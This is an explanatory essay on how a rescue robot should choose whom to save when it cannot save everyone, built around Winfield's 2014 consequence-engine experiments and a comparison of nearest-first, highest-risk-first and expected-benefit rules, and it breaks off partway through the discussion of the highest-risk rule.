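# Whom should a robot save? Rule-based and outcome-based choices when it cannot rescue everyone

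## The problem: one robot and two people heading for a hole

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines whose behaviour takes account of right and wrong. Rescue is one of its easier problems to state. A robot detects several people in danger and cannot be sure of reaching them all, so its program has to determine where it goes first. Its designers could program it to go to the nearest person, or to the one most likely to come to harm. They could program it to save everybody without specifying an order. They could also have it predict the outcome of each possible action and take the one that prevents the most harm. These instructions will often send the robot to the same person. When they don't, the designers' choice of instruction determines who gets help, and they made that choice before they knew who would be in danger.

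Researchers have seldom tested such instructions on physical robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 machines with some ethical theory built in, a few of them working robots and many only designs on paper, and found that over half had been evaluated informally or not at all. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports a physical test. The researchers built a small robot that could predict that somebody was about to fall into a hole and drive over to prevent it, then gave it two people to save at once. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes these trials, and a later repeat on humanoid robots, as probably the first experiments on a robot facing an ethical dilemma.

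### How the robot looks ahead

The rescuer is an e-puck, a wheeled research robot about as big as a hockey puck. Winfield calls it the A-robot, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. It has a goal position on the far side of a 220 by 180 cm arena, and a hole 60 cm square lies on the way. The floor is actually flat, and the hole exists only as coordinates in the A-robot's program. Other e-pucks act as proxies for the humans. They have no information about the hole, and each drives straight ahead until its infrared sensors detect an obstacle, then swerves. The A-robot cannot grab a proxy, so it rescues one by driving into its path to make it swerve.

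Unlike an ordinary mobile robot, the A-robot has a component that Winfield and colleagues call the consequence engine. This is a simulator of the robot itself, the proxies and the arena, and it runs alongside the normal controller and can override it. Every half second, the engine takes the current positions and headings of the A-robot and the proxies from a motion-tracking system and starts a new round of simulations. It simulates the A-robot carrying out each candidate action in turn for ten seconds and records what happens to the robot and to each proxy. The simulator runs at about 600 times real time, so half a second of computing allows 300 seconds of simulation, enough for 30 candidate actions. Winfield and colleagues chose 30 actions, each a drive to one point on a 6 by 5 grid around the hole and the goal. Some of the points lie inside the hole.

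The paper uses a smaller example to explain how the engine scores what it finds. A robot and a human are both approaching a hole, and the robot has four possible moves. An outcome scores 0 if it is safe and 10 if somebody falls in. A low-speed collision, which is unsafe but probably not serious, scores 4. The robot and the human get separate scores.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
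|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

One if-then rule selects the action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the second part of the rule applies, and the robot moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the human before she reaches the edge, even though it would be safer standing still. If the human were out of the way, her score would be the same for every action, and the robot would be free to turn left or stop.

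This rule is modelled on Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which he set out in his 1942 story "Runaround". The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. Ordinary safety engineering satisfies the first part by making the robot stop whenever someone steps in front of it. But a robot that stands still while a person walks into a hole has broken the second part. Where the two parts conflict, the if-then rule allows a minor collision to prevent a fall. When the human's safety is not at stake, it also has the robot protect itself, much as Asimov's Third Law requires. Winfield and colleagues call the robot "minimally ethical" and say that an ethicist might not accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

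Scoring was more complicated on the real robot than in the table. The robot had 30 candidate actions to compare, so it used a formula based on potential functions, which assign a value to every point on the floor. One function draws the A-robot towards its goal. Another, stronger one switches on only when the simulation shows a proxy in danger, and it raises the value of points that bring the robot towards that proxy. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the total as a weighted sum of how close an action brings the robot to its goal, whether it leaves the robot in danger, whether it leaves a proxy in danger, and how close it brings the robot to the proxies. The robot takes the action with the highest total. Once there is danger, the last term raises an action's score for bringing the robot closer to a proxy, whether or not the simulation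 shows that proxy falling. The 2014 paper describes the function behind this term as not strictly necessary, but kept because it made the robot react much faster.

### Three trials

In the first trial the A-robot drove alone. The direct line from its start to its goal ran through the hole, but the robot went round it in every run.

The second trial added one proxy heading straight for the hole, and the A-robot saved it in every run. In the illustrated run, the robot set off on its usual route, changed course at about four seconds when the simulation showed the proxy falling, and intercepted it a second and a half later. The robot then went on to reach its goal.

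The third trial added a second proxy. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and pointed at it, while the A-robot's start and goal stayed the same. The paper gives the results as percentages, and Winfield gave the counts in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), a post on the robotics site Robohub. In 33 runs, the A-robot saved neither proxy in 14, one in 16 and both in 3. It therefore saved 22 of 66 proxies, although it had never failed when there was only one to save. The 42% rate of total failure is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 59%) but well above zero, and Winfield thought there had clearly been time to rescue one proxy. In one failed run, the A-robot had detected danger to both proxies by 5.7 seconds. By 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either, and it then turned round and drove safely to its goal.

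Those failures came from dithering. The robot switched between the two proxies so often that time ran out for both, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute to its having, in effect, no memory. The successes are harder to explain. If two proxies are equally far from the hole and on equally dangerous courses, the if-then rule gives the A-robot no reason to prefer either. Suppose the scores from the table apply to each proxy. Driving at one leaves the pair at 4 and 10, driving at the other leaves them at 10 and 4, and the total is 14 both times. The published rule covers only one human, but any extension that treats two humans alike will end in this tie.

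Winfield and colleagues answer that noise broke the tie. The robots never started from exactly the same spots or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy before the other. Because the engine ran only twice a second, the A-robot could be on its way to the first proxy before the engine detected danger to the second. A proxy that started just 3.5 cm nearer the hole would be detected as endangered a full cycle earlier, because the proxies covered 0.7 m in the ten seconds that the engine looked ahead, or about 3.5 cm between calculations. Once the A-robot had turned the first proxy aside, the run became a repeat of the second trial, and in three runs it still had time to reach the other proxy.

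A journalist who covered the work the following year reported instead that when the robot saved one proxy, it had usually moved first to the slightly closer one. The authors attribute the robot's choice to the order in which it detected the proxies, so distance need not matter. The journalist's account implies that the A-robot behaved much as if it had been instructed to go to the nearest person, although it had no such instruction. The paper doesn't report how often the rescued proxy was the nearer one, so its figures can't show which account is right.

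Both accounts may well be right. Dennis and colleagues attribute the results to noise and to starting conditions, which affected which proxy moved first and whether the A-robot had time to reach both. Once both proxies were in danger, the closeness term in the scoring would also tend to favour whichever one the A-robot could get nearer to. If that is what happened, the designers unintentionally made the robot favour the nearest person by keeping a term meant to help it react quickly.

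The team considered the obvious fix, a tie-breaking rule, but deliberately left it out. They write in the paper that such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds, and that roboticists and ethicists will have to design ethical robots together. In the Robohub post, Winfield added that the team also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

The wish for a balanced test is a sound reason from the standpoint of experimental design. The ethical reason is weaker, because a robot without a tie-breaker still does something, and in 14 runs this one lost both proxies. Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar point when they argue, against people who would keep machines from acting wherever there is no consensus on the right thing to do, that a decision not to act also has a moral side. Without a rule for choosing between the proxies, start times and tracking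 cycles, and perhaps the closeness term, determined the choice. These are hard to see as anything but engineering grounds. The authors had good reason to doubt that they were the right people to pick the rule, but their robot was going to follow some policy whether or not they picked one.

### Rule-based and outcome-based choice

The instructions a designer might have added fall into two kinds. In a *rule-based choice*, the robot picks a person by a feature chosen in advance, such as distance, without comparing the results of its options. In an *outcome-based choice*, the robot predicts the result of each available action and picks the one with the best predicted result.

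Philosophers draw a related distinction between deontology and consequentialism. On a deontological view, an action is right if it accords with the moral rules or duties that apply; on a consequentialist view, it is right if it produces the most well-being or utility. These are theories of what makes an action right, whereas rule-based and outcome-based choice differ in what the robot computes. A designer who cares only about consequences might still install a rule about distance, believing that robots with that rule save more people in the long run.

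The A-robot shows that a choice can be both rule-based and outcome-based. Its designers wrote an if-then rule that it cannot help following, and the rule ranks actions by how much danger each leaves the human in. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the 2014 paper and told Winfield that he was assuming "an essentially consequentialist approach to ethics". He published her comment in another post, Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), and accepted the description. Later in the post, he calls the robot's choices compelled, because they follow from harm-minimisation rules that its programmers hard-coded.

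Reilly-Cooper meant the label as a modest claim. She thought any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to consequences, even if it also gives weight to other things. Winfield could therefore claim that the A-robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration. She did not think he needed to make the much stronger claim that it could choose the right action all things considered.

Others who have tried to classify the robot have also described it in terms of both rules and consequences. Winfield himself writes of "simple consequentialist ethics with rules based on Asimov's famous laws". Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist sort each machine in their survey by ethical theory, and they placed the 2014 robot with the consequentialist systems. When they sorted the same machines by technology, they placed it under rules combined with optimisation.

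Programmers have also turned Asimov's laws from rules into rankings of outcomes. The laws are written as prohibitions in order of priority, but a prohibition alone does not help a robot choose when every available action breaks it to some degree. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a test version in which one task is preferable to another under the First Law if it keeps the human further from danger. Vanderelst and Winfield later put a consequence engine into a humanoid robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that this engine counted each breach of a law as a negative utility, largest for the First Law and smallest for the Third. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) lists the measures used to calculate the scores in the two versions of the robot, including how close any human is to danger and how close the robot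 is to danger and to its goal.

Translating a prohibition into a sum of scores could make it less strict, because a large gain in one score can in principle outweigh a loss in another. Designers can prevent this by giving one score so much weight that nothing else can outweigh it, and according to Dennis and colleagues, the 2014 team did so. The sum then works like a strict order of priority, so the robot would reject any action that was bad enough for a human, however well it served the robot's own goal.

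One can tell which kind of choice a robot is making by changing only its forecast and keeping the feature named in the rule the same. If the nearest person can still be reached but no longer helped, a robot that chooses by distance still goes to her, while one that chooses by outcomes goes to someone else. In the example with four moves, if a collision would no longer keep the human out of the hole, her score for that action would rise from 4 to 10. All four of her scores would then be equal, and the robot would look after itself. The fixed if-then rule therefore produces outcome-based choices. The closeness term on the real robot is rule-based, since it rewards nearness to an endangered proxy whether or not getting near will help. The real robot was thus mostly outcome-based, with a small rule-based component.

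### Ana, Ben and Cem

The 2014 trials cannot show how the various instructions lead to different choices, because the experimenters made the two proxies as alike as they could. The danger scores are also too coarse to show this. A score of 10 means that the human falls in the simulation, but no score covers a human who may well notice the hole and stop, or a rescue that might fail. Real emergencies often involve both kinds of uncertainty, and describing them takes two further quantities.

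A person's *baseline risk* is the probability that she comes to harm if the robot does nothing for her. Her *rescue benefit* is the baseline risk minus the risk that remains if the robot goes to her. With *b* for the baseline risk and *r* for the remaining risk:

rescue benefit = *b* − *r*

It is often easier to estimate *s*, the chance that a rescue works. If a successful rescue removes the danger entirely and a failed one leaves it unchanged, then *r* = *b* × (1 − *s*), and the rescue benefit is *b* × *s*. The benefit is therefore zero whenever either *b* or *s* is zero, however high the other is. For example, it is zero for someone who is certain to fall and whom the robot cannot help, and for someone who is in no danger but whom the robot could easily reach. In the second trial, the single proxy was heading straight for the hole and the A-robot always turned it aside, so its baseline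 risk and rescue benefit were both 1, the highest possible value. In the third trial, the two proxies had practically the same baseline risk and the same chance of rescue, so neither quantity could have broken the tie.

In an invented, unbalanced case, a robot stands in a yard with a long open trench and has time to go to only one person. Ana is 2 m away, strolling near the edge, and will probably see the trench herself. Ben is 5 m away and walking towards it while looking at his phone. Cem is 8 m away and has already slipped at the edge. He will fall unless somebody catches him, and the robot will almost certainly get there too late.

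| Person | Distance | Baseline risk | Chance that rescue works | Remaining risk if the robot goes | Rescue benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 m | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.285 |
| Ben | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Cem | 8 m | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Three rules now send the robot to three different people. The *nearest-first rule* sends it to Ana, the endangered person it can reach soonest. The *highest-risk-first rule* sends it to Cem, the person most likely to come to harm if nobody helps. The *expected-benefit rule* sends it to Ben, because that action has the largest total rescue benefit. An instruction to prevent harm to everyone, with no order of priority, does not single out anyone, which is roughly the position the A-robot was in.

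The expected number of falls depends heavily on what the robot does. If it stays where it is, that number is 0.3 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.2. Going to Ana lowers it to 1.915, going to Ben to 1.48, and going to Cem to 2.1. Over a thousand such emergencies, always going to the person in Ana's position would prevent about 285 falls, compared with about 720 for Ben's position and about 100 for Cem's.

Scoring the three instructions by falls prevented already assumes an outcome-based view, so it doesn't establish that the robot should go to Ben. Someone who thinks that Cem has the strongest claim because he is in the gravest danger would not be persuaded by hearing that going to Ben is expected to prevent more falls. The calculation is also easier here than it would be in a real yard, because the case treats all three falls as equally bad and gives the robot correct probabilities. The A-robot had no such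 probabilities. Its engine assumed that every proxy would carry on in a straight line at its current speed, and coped with the errors by checking again half a second later. A robot could directly measure only the distances in the table and would have to estimate the other figures.

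## Saving the nearest person

To follow the nearest-first rule, a robot lists everyone in danger, estimates how long it would take to reach each person, and drives to the one it can reach soonest. Once that person is safe or beyond help, the robot takes them off the list and starts again from its current position.

### What counts as nearest

A person who is farther away can be quicker to reach. Someone 3 m away behind a wall may take a minute to reach, while someone 10 m down an open corridor takes ten seconds. A robot that uses straight-line distance would go to the person behind the wall first. The rule as defined here uses time, so the robot needs a map and a path as well as its own position and the person's.

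A robot that saves the nearest person also needs a test of who is in danger. Without one, it would drive to whoever was closest, even a bystander in no danger. The 2014 robot had a yes-or-no test, since a proxy either fell in the simulation or did not. A designer who works with probabilities has to choose a threshold. If "in danger" means a baseline risk of at least 0.2, Ana counts, at 0.3, and the robot goes to her. If the threshold is 0.5, she doesn't count, and under the same rule the robot goes to Ben. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk counts as danger before the robot compares distances, and a modest change in that decision can redirect the robot.

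### What the rule optimises

The rule picks the person in danger whom the robot can reach soonest, so it minimises the time until the first arrival. If every rescue takes equally long after the robot arrives, the rule also minimises the time until the first rescue is complete. But freeing a trapped leg takes longer than turning someone away from an edge, so a designer who cared about completed rescues would add that working time to *t*.

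Reaching somebody quickly is a different aim from saving as many people as possible, but there are conditions under which the two coincide. Suppose that the robot has time for one rescue, that everyone has the same baseline risk *b*, and that the chance of success depends only on delay. Call that chance *s*(*t*), which falls as *t* grows. Then

rescue benefit = *b* × *s*(*t*)

and because *b* is the same for everyone, the person with the smallest *t* has the largest rescue benefit. If *b* is 0.9, for example, and the chance of success starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 with every second, people who are 2, 5 and 8 seconds away have rescue benefits of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.18. The nearest-first rule and the expected-benefit rule choose the same person, and the nearest-first rule does so without any of these probabilities.

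If either condition fails, the two rules can lead to different choices. Ana's baseline risk is much lower than Ben's, so being close to her is a weaker reason to save her. Success can also depend on more than delay, such as whether the robot is strong enough to hold the person it reaches. If there is time for several rescues, a third condition applies, because going to the nearest person may take the robot away from all the others.

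### The case for it

The rule's main attraction is that the robot needs little information. Apart from the danger test, it needs only positions and a map to work out travel times. It doesn't have to estimate how likely Ben is to look up from his phone.

The rule is also quick to apply, though this matters less when the robot has few people to choose among. A fuller calculation can take much longer. In *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026), which plans routes for search drones, an exact solver found the best routes for small problems but could not finish larger ones within its time limit. The planner therefore uses an approximate method, with 120 seconds to produce a usable plan. A robot with ten seconds to act could not wait that long. But choosing among three people in a yard is a far smaller problem, and the 2014 robot simulated 30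 actions every half second.

Nearest-first also makes a robot less likely to dither, at least when people keep still. Suppose Ana is nearer than Ben, and the robot travels towards her for one second. It is now one second closer to Ana and at most one second closer to Ben, so Ana is still nearer. Even if the two start equally far away and measurement noise makes one seem a centimetre nearer, the robot tends to stick with that person. The argument is weaker when people move, since Ana could walk away from the robot while Ben walks towards it. Still, a rule of this kind would probably have prevented at least some of the 14 total failures in 2014.

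Bystanders can also predict what the robot will do. Someone who sees it set off for the nearest person knows that she should run to the other one. She could not know this if the robot chose using a calculation hidden from her.

Finally, the rule ignores who people are. The robot needs no information about anyone's age, health, job or supposed worth, and if two people in equal danger swapped places, their priorities would swap too. This matters to designers who do not want to rank human lives and might reasonably fear that a robot with a more elaborate formula would do so.

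### When the nearest person is the wrong one

In Ana's case, the rule wastes a rescue on someone who probably doesn't need it. The robot nearly always succeeds in reaching her, but in about 700 of 1,000 such emergencies she would have seen the trench anyway. If the robot goes to her each time instead of to Ben, there are about 435 more falls per 1,000 emergencies. Raising the danger threshold to 0.5 solves the problem as described, but only because Ana's risk is below 0.5. If her baseline risk were 0.6, the robot would go to her again, although her rescue benefit would be 0.57 and Ben's would still be 0.72.

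No threshold helps when the near person is in real danger but could have waited. Suppose Dora is 2 m to the robot's left and will reach the trench in 20 seconds, while Emil is 5 m to its right and will reach it in 6. Both will certainly fall without help, the robot moves at 1 m per second, and each rescue takes no time once the robot arrives. Under nearest-first, the robot reaches Dora after 2 seconds, then travels 7 m to Emil and arrives after 9 seconds, 3 seconds too late. If it had gone to Emil first, it would have reached him after 5 seconds and Dora after 12, saving both. Nearest-first fails here because it ignores how much time each person has left.

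Nearest-first can also save fewer people when a group is further away. Suppose one person is 4 m to the west, three people walking together are 6 m to the east, and all four will reach an edge in 8 seconds. If the robot goes west, it saves one person but can't reach the others until the fourteenth second. If it goes east, it can block the path of all three after 6 seconds, but it loses the one. Some philosophers deny that the larger number should decide such a case. Their objection to counting people doesn't support nearest-first, which ignores numbers only because it chooses by distance. The rule would send the robot west even if there were thirty people to the east, and it would send the robot east to save the three if they were closer than the one.

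### Where the robot is parked

If a robot saves the nearest person first, where it waits between emergencies helps determine whom it saves. A robot that always waits at the east door of a factory is always closer to the people who work at the east end, so it will save them before those at the west end. The rule would work rather like a lottery if people's positions relative to the robot varied at random between emergencies, because everyone would have the same chance of being nearest.

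*Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) examined this kind of bias in a simulated drone that searches for disaster victims in Oxford. The drone sets off from a fire station in the city centre and can travel only a limited distance before returning there to recharge. The researchers used the 2011 census to work out how many people the drone would find along a given route, and their age, ethnicity and gender.

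One route covers about a square kilometre around the station thoroughly, because so many people live there. More than half of the people the drone finds on this route are aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% in the city as a whole, because students live in the centre while older residents are more scattered and live further out. Brandão and colleagues point out that the students could arguably survive longer without help. Nobody told the drone to prefer the young, so the researchers call the result indirect discrimination, meaning that a policy has worse effects on one group without singling it out. A rule that ignores people's characteristics can therefore still favour some groups if different groups live in different places.

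The researchers then searched for better routes with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate routes and repeatedly varies the most promising ones. They scored each route by how many people the drone would find and how closely their ages matched the city's. On the resulting routes, between 17 and 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. None of these routes matched the city exactly, and those that came closer found fewer people. But in this city, even the route that found the most people did better on both measures than the search around the station. It found slightly more people, with a much more even mix of ages, because it passed through crowded districts further out.

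This study is only an indirect test of nearest-first. The simulated planner searched the centre because it was crowded, but a drone that began with the closest streets would have covered much the same area. The drone was also looking for people whose positions it did not know, which is different from passing over someone it has seen in danger. The study counts people found, so it can't show how many more would have died under either plan.

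Designers can reduce the bias without abandoning the rule by moving the base, an option that Brandão and colleagues mention, or by rotating the robot among several waiting places. They could also park it where accidents are most frequent. This outcome-based choice of parking place would then largely determine whom the nearest-first rule saves. However, correcting for one characteristic may not correct for others. When the researchers optimised the routes for ethnicity, the people found were still unrepresentative in age and gender. Disaster areas often lack statistics on these characteristics. For such areas, Brandão (2020), a shorter paper also called *Fair navigation planning*, suggests being fair to places instead by controlling how often the robot visits each one.

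### Distance in the search robots of 2026

Recent designs for search-and-rescue robots nearly all take distance into account, but they differ in how much they leave to it. Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, come close to pure nearest-first when it comes to choosing among known victims. They simulate a team of robots that explore a burning building and lead people out, with a central program handing out the tasks. For each pairing of a robot with a task, the program calculates

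utility = reward × suitability − distance − crowding penalty

The reward is larger for rescuing than for exploring, but it is the same for every victim. Suitability is a property of the robot, and the crowding penalty discourages it from going where other robots are already searching or idle. So with one robot and two victims, the choice depends only on their distance from the robot. The formula has no term for how close the fire is to either victim.

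The formula also uses straight-line distance. The program picks the pairing with the highest utility before it searches its map for a path. If there is no path, the victim goes back on the waiting list. Otherwise the assignment stands, however long the path is. A robot could therefore take a long detour to reach a person behind a wall while someone else waits down an open corridor.

In *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue*, Farias, Martin and colleagues (2026) treat distance as one of five factors in choosing where a robot should search next. Their simulated four-legged robot explores a building without a map and repeatedly chooses a frontier, a boundary between mapped and unmapped space. A frontier scores higher if it is likely to reveal more new space, if the robot has observed the area poorly so far, or if it is close to possible signs of a victim. It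 loses points for difficult terrain and travel distance. They compared this "situation-aware" score with three simpler methods, one of which always goes to the nearest frontier. They ran each method 20 times in a cluttered scene with two victims.

| Method | Average time to first victim | Average victims found, out of 2 | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier | 326.4 s | 1.80 | 18 of 20 |
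| Risk-aware | 343.7 s | 1.95 | 19 of 20 |
| Situation-aware | 349.4 s | 2.00 | 20 of 20 |
| Information gain | 459.1 s | 1.55 | 14 of 20 |

The robot that went to the nearest frontier found its first victim soonest, 23 seconds ahead of the situation-aware one, but found fewer victims in total, as expected of a rule that minimises the time to the first rescue. The evidence is thin, because the gap in completed runs is only two out of 20, which could easily be chance, and the average time leaves out any run in which the robot found nobody. In an easier scene with a single victim, the nearest-frontier method was slower to find that victim than two of the other three methods, while the situation-aware method did worst, completing 15 runs against 17 for nearest-frontier. Going to the nearest frontier also differs from going to the nearest person, since the frontier may lead to an empty room.

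The drone planner with the 120-second limit uses distance differently. One version limits how far the drones may fly and looks for the routes on which they are most likely to detect people. Places near the base get no priority for being close, but reaching them uses less of the allowance. Another version requires a minimum level of coverage and then makes the routes as short as possible. In both versions, distance matters because flying uses up a limited resource, and the planner decides how to use that resource based on where people are likely to be.

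### Whether nearness matters in itself

In most of these examples, people near the robot benefit because help reaches them sooner. To test whether nearness matters in itself, we need a case where delay makes no difference. Suppose two people have swallowed the same poison, and the robot carries a single dose of an antidote that works equally well at any time in the next hour. One person is 10 m away and the other 50 m. The robot can easily reach either, and the nearest-first rule gives the dose to the closer one. Is there any moral reason to prefer her?

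The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that distance gives no such reason. He held that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should therefore wade in, since muddy clothes matter far less than a death. The principle does not mention distance, so for Singer it makes no moral difference whether the person we can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger in Bengal. He did allow that we may be better able to judge what a nearby person needs and to provide it, which would be a reason to help her first. That reason fits a rescue robot well, but it makes nearness matter only as a means to giving better help, and it does not apply to the two people who have been poisoned.

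Frances Kamm is the best-known defender of the view that nearness itself can strengthen our duty to help. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) describes the usual question as whether we have a stronger duty to help strangers near us just because they are near, when everything else is equal. According to *Charity Obligations*, a University of Southampton teaching page, she argues that what is close "looms larger" from a human being's point of view than what is far away. She holds that morality permits us to act from this point of view instead of treating all places alike, and that if we do, we take on strong duties to those near us.

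One objection is that nearness alone cannot be a reason to help, since we have no reason to help someone nearby who is safe. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes features that count in favour of an action from features that only strengthen other reasons for it. Nearness could at most strengthen the reason that comes from a person's need, so a greater need further away could outweigh it. Nearest-first does not allow for that, because it always chooses the closer of two people on the list, however much worse off the other is. Someone who thinks distance matters could therefore still reject the rule.

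Kamm's argument is also hard to apply to a robot. It relies on the idea that people may view the world from their own position, which makes sense for a person with a life of her own. A rescue robot has no such life, and the designers who wrote its instructions were not near anyone in the yard.

Singer and Kamm also disagree mostly about when a person must help at all, and whether she may keep her money when a stranger is far away but must help one drowning in front of her. The robot is more like a lifeguard on duty, who must help every swimmer on her stretch of beach, whether ten metres out or forty, and still has to choose if two are in trouble. A duty to sacrifice more for near strangers than for distant ones would not automatically settle which swimmer she should save when she owes help to both and both rescues require the same sacrifice.

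Many people nevertheless feel that a person right in front of them has a special claim. But nearby victims usually differ from distant ones in other ways. We see their plight directly, they are more likely to belong to our own group, and our help is more likely to work. In five experiments reported in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann separated distance from such factors and found that distance alone did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help. This finding about what people feel can't settle what they ought to do, but it weakens any defence of distance that appeals to our reactions to cases like the pond, because those reactions seem to depend on the other factors.

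In a companion study, *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments* (2013), Nagel and Waldmann asked when it matters how close a person's means of helping are to the victim, rather than how close the person is. They found that closer means can increase the sense of obligation under some conditions. If people regard a rescue robot as its owner's means of helping, they might think she has more of a duty to someone next to her robot, even if she is in another city. That judgement would be about whether she has to send the robot and would leave open which of two people it should go to.

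For the two poisoned people, nearest-first is an acceptable tie-breaker, but a coin toss would be just as good, and fairer if the robot is always parked in the same place. Where delay does reduce the chance of survival, Singer's principle and the rule can agree, because distance matters only by affecting how long the robot takes to reach someone. They agree only when delay is the main difference between the people in danger, whereas Ana and Ben differ far more in how likely they are to fall.

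## Saving the person most likely to fall

The highest-risk-first rule is based only on that difference. The robot estimates everyone's baseline risk and goes to the person with the highest. In the yard with the trench, that is Cem, who has already slipped. The robot needs no threshold for who counts as endangered, because a bystander in no danger ranks last.

### What "most at risk" can mean

In everyday speech, "the person most at risk" can mean the one most likely to be harmed, the one who will be harmed soonest or the one facing the worst harm. The rule uses only likelihood. Suppose Farah is reading as she walks towards a shallow ditch, while Gus is wandering about near an open lift shaft. If Farah is more likely to fall, a robot following the rule saves her, even though Gus's fall would probably be worse.

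| Person | Chance of falling | Time until the fall | Result of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.9 | 15 s | Sprained ankle |
| Gus | 0.4 | 6 s | Death |

The highest-risk-first rule sends the robot to Farah to prevent a probable sprain, although Gus has a 40% chance of dying within seconds. A robot that ranked people by urgency or severity would go to Gus.

The designers could count only death and lasting injury as harm, which would lower Farah's baseline risk to nearly zero. That works if the remaining harms are about equally bad, but the robot would still save someone with a 0.5 chance of losing a foot before someone with a 0.4 chance of dying. To avoid that mistake, it would have to multiply each probability by a number for how bad the harm is, and somebody would have to decide how many lost feet are as bad as a death.

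Ignoring urgency causes trouble even when all the harms are the same. Dora and Emil are walking towards a trench from opposite sides of the robot, and both are certain to fall without help. Their baseline risks are equal, so the rule doesn't settle whom to help first. But the robot can save both only if it starts with Emil. If the designers break the tie by distance, it starts with Dora and fails to save Emil.

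### The case for it

The rule is appealing because it sends help where the need is greatest. Ana would probably be fine without the robot, but someone with a baseline risk close to 1 would almost certainly come to harm. The ranking also doesn't depend on where the robot is parked, so it doesn't disadvantage people at the far end of a factory.

If a rescue is equally likely to work for everyone, the rule also prevents the most harm. The rescue benefit is *b* × *s*, where *b* is the person's baseline risk and *s* is the chance that the rescue works. With *s* equal for everyone, the person with the largest *b* has the largest benefit, so the robot doesn't need to know the value of *s*.

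The rule can also be justified even when the chances of success differ, because for a single rescue it makes the highest risk that anybody is left with as low as possible. The robot can lower the highest risk only by going to the person at the top of the list, whose risk otherwise stays the same. In the yard, going to Cem leaves both him and Ben at 0.9, while going to Ben leaves Cem at 1.0. A designer who cared most about the person with the worst prospects could defend going to Cem on this ground, even though it leads to more falls overall.

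Medicine has a similar principle, treating the sickest first. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* explains that favouring the worst-off means giving priority to the patients at greatest risk of dying without treatment, which amounts to ranking them by baseline risk. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, 48.5% of 754 respondents chose "sickest first" as the main principle in one scenario, and 54.1% of 614 did so in another. In the second scenario, 44.5% of physicians chose it, compared with 58.3% of lay people. Physicians may think more readily of patients whom treatment can't save, but we can't infer that from the percentages alone.

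### Two medical objections

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight principles for deciding who gets a scarce organ or vaccine. Some treat everyone alike, some put the worst-off first, some aim for the greatest total benefit and some reward usefulness to society. Persad and his colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough, so a fair system has to combine several.

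*How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports that these ethicists consider most of the eight allocation methods fair but reject sickest-first and waiting lists as morally unjustifiable. They object that sickest-first ignores a patient's prognosis and favours today's sickest over people who might be even worse off later. Other ethicists dispute their positions.

The objection about prognosis applies to the robot. Baseline risk predicts what will happen without help, so it doesn't indicate whether help would work.

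The objection about the future applies if the robot ranks people by their current condition. A doctor who ranks patients this way may pass over someone who will be much worse tomorrow. A correct baseline risk avoids this problem because it is high for anyone who will eventually come to harm, even if they look steady now. But the objection still applies if other people may get into danger later. Suppose the robot has only one airbag. If it uses the airbag now for someone with a risk of 0.6, it will have none for a person who slips a minute later and has a risk of 1.0. The rule ranks only the people already in danger, so it provides no reason to keep the airbag for later.

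### When the rescue cannot work

If the robot goes to Cem, it uses its only rescue for a benefit of 0.10. In a thousand such emergencies, it would prevent about 620 fewer falls than if it went to Ben each time, and about 185 fewer than under nearest-first, which sends it to Ana. Moving Cem further away would not change the ranking, so the robot would still set out for him if he were 80 m away and it had no chance of catching him.

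The rule can also choose badly when the person most likely to fall could still be saved. Suppose one person has a 0.91 probability of falling and the robot has a 20% chance of saving them, while another has a 0.90 probability of falling and the robot has a 90% chance of saving them. The rule picks the first person, even though the benefit of helping them is about 0.18, compared with 0.81 for the second.

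An obvious fix is to exclude anyone the robot cannot reach in time. Cem has a 10% chance of being reached in time, so the designers need to set a minimum. A minimum of 20% would exclude Cem and send the robot to Ben, while a minimum of 5% would send it to Cem.

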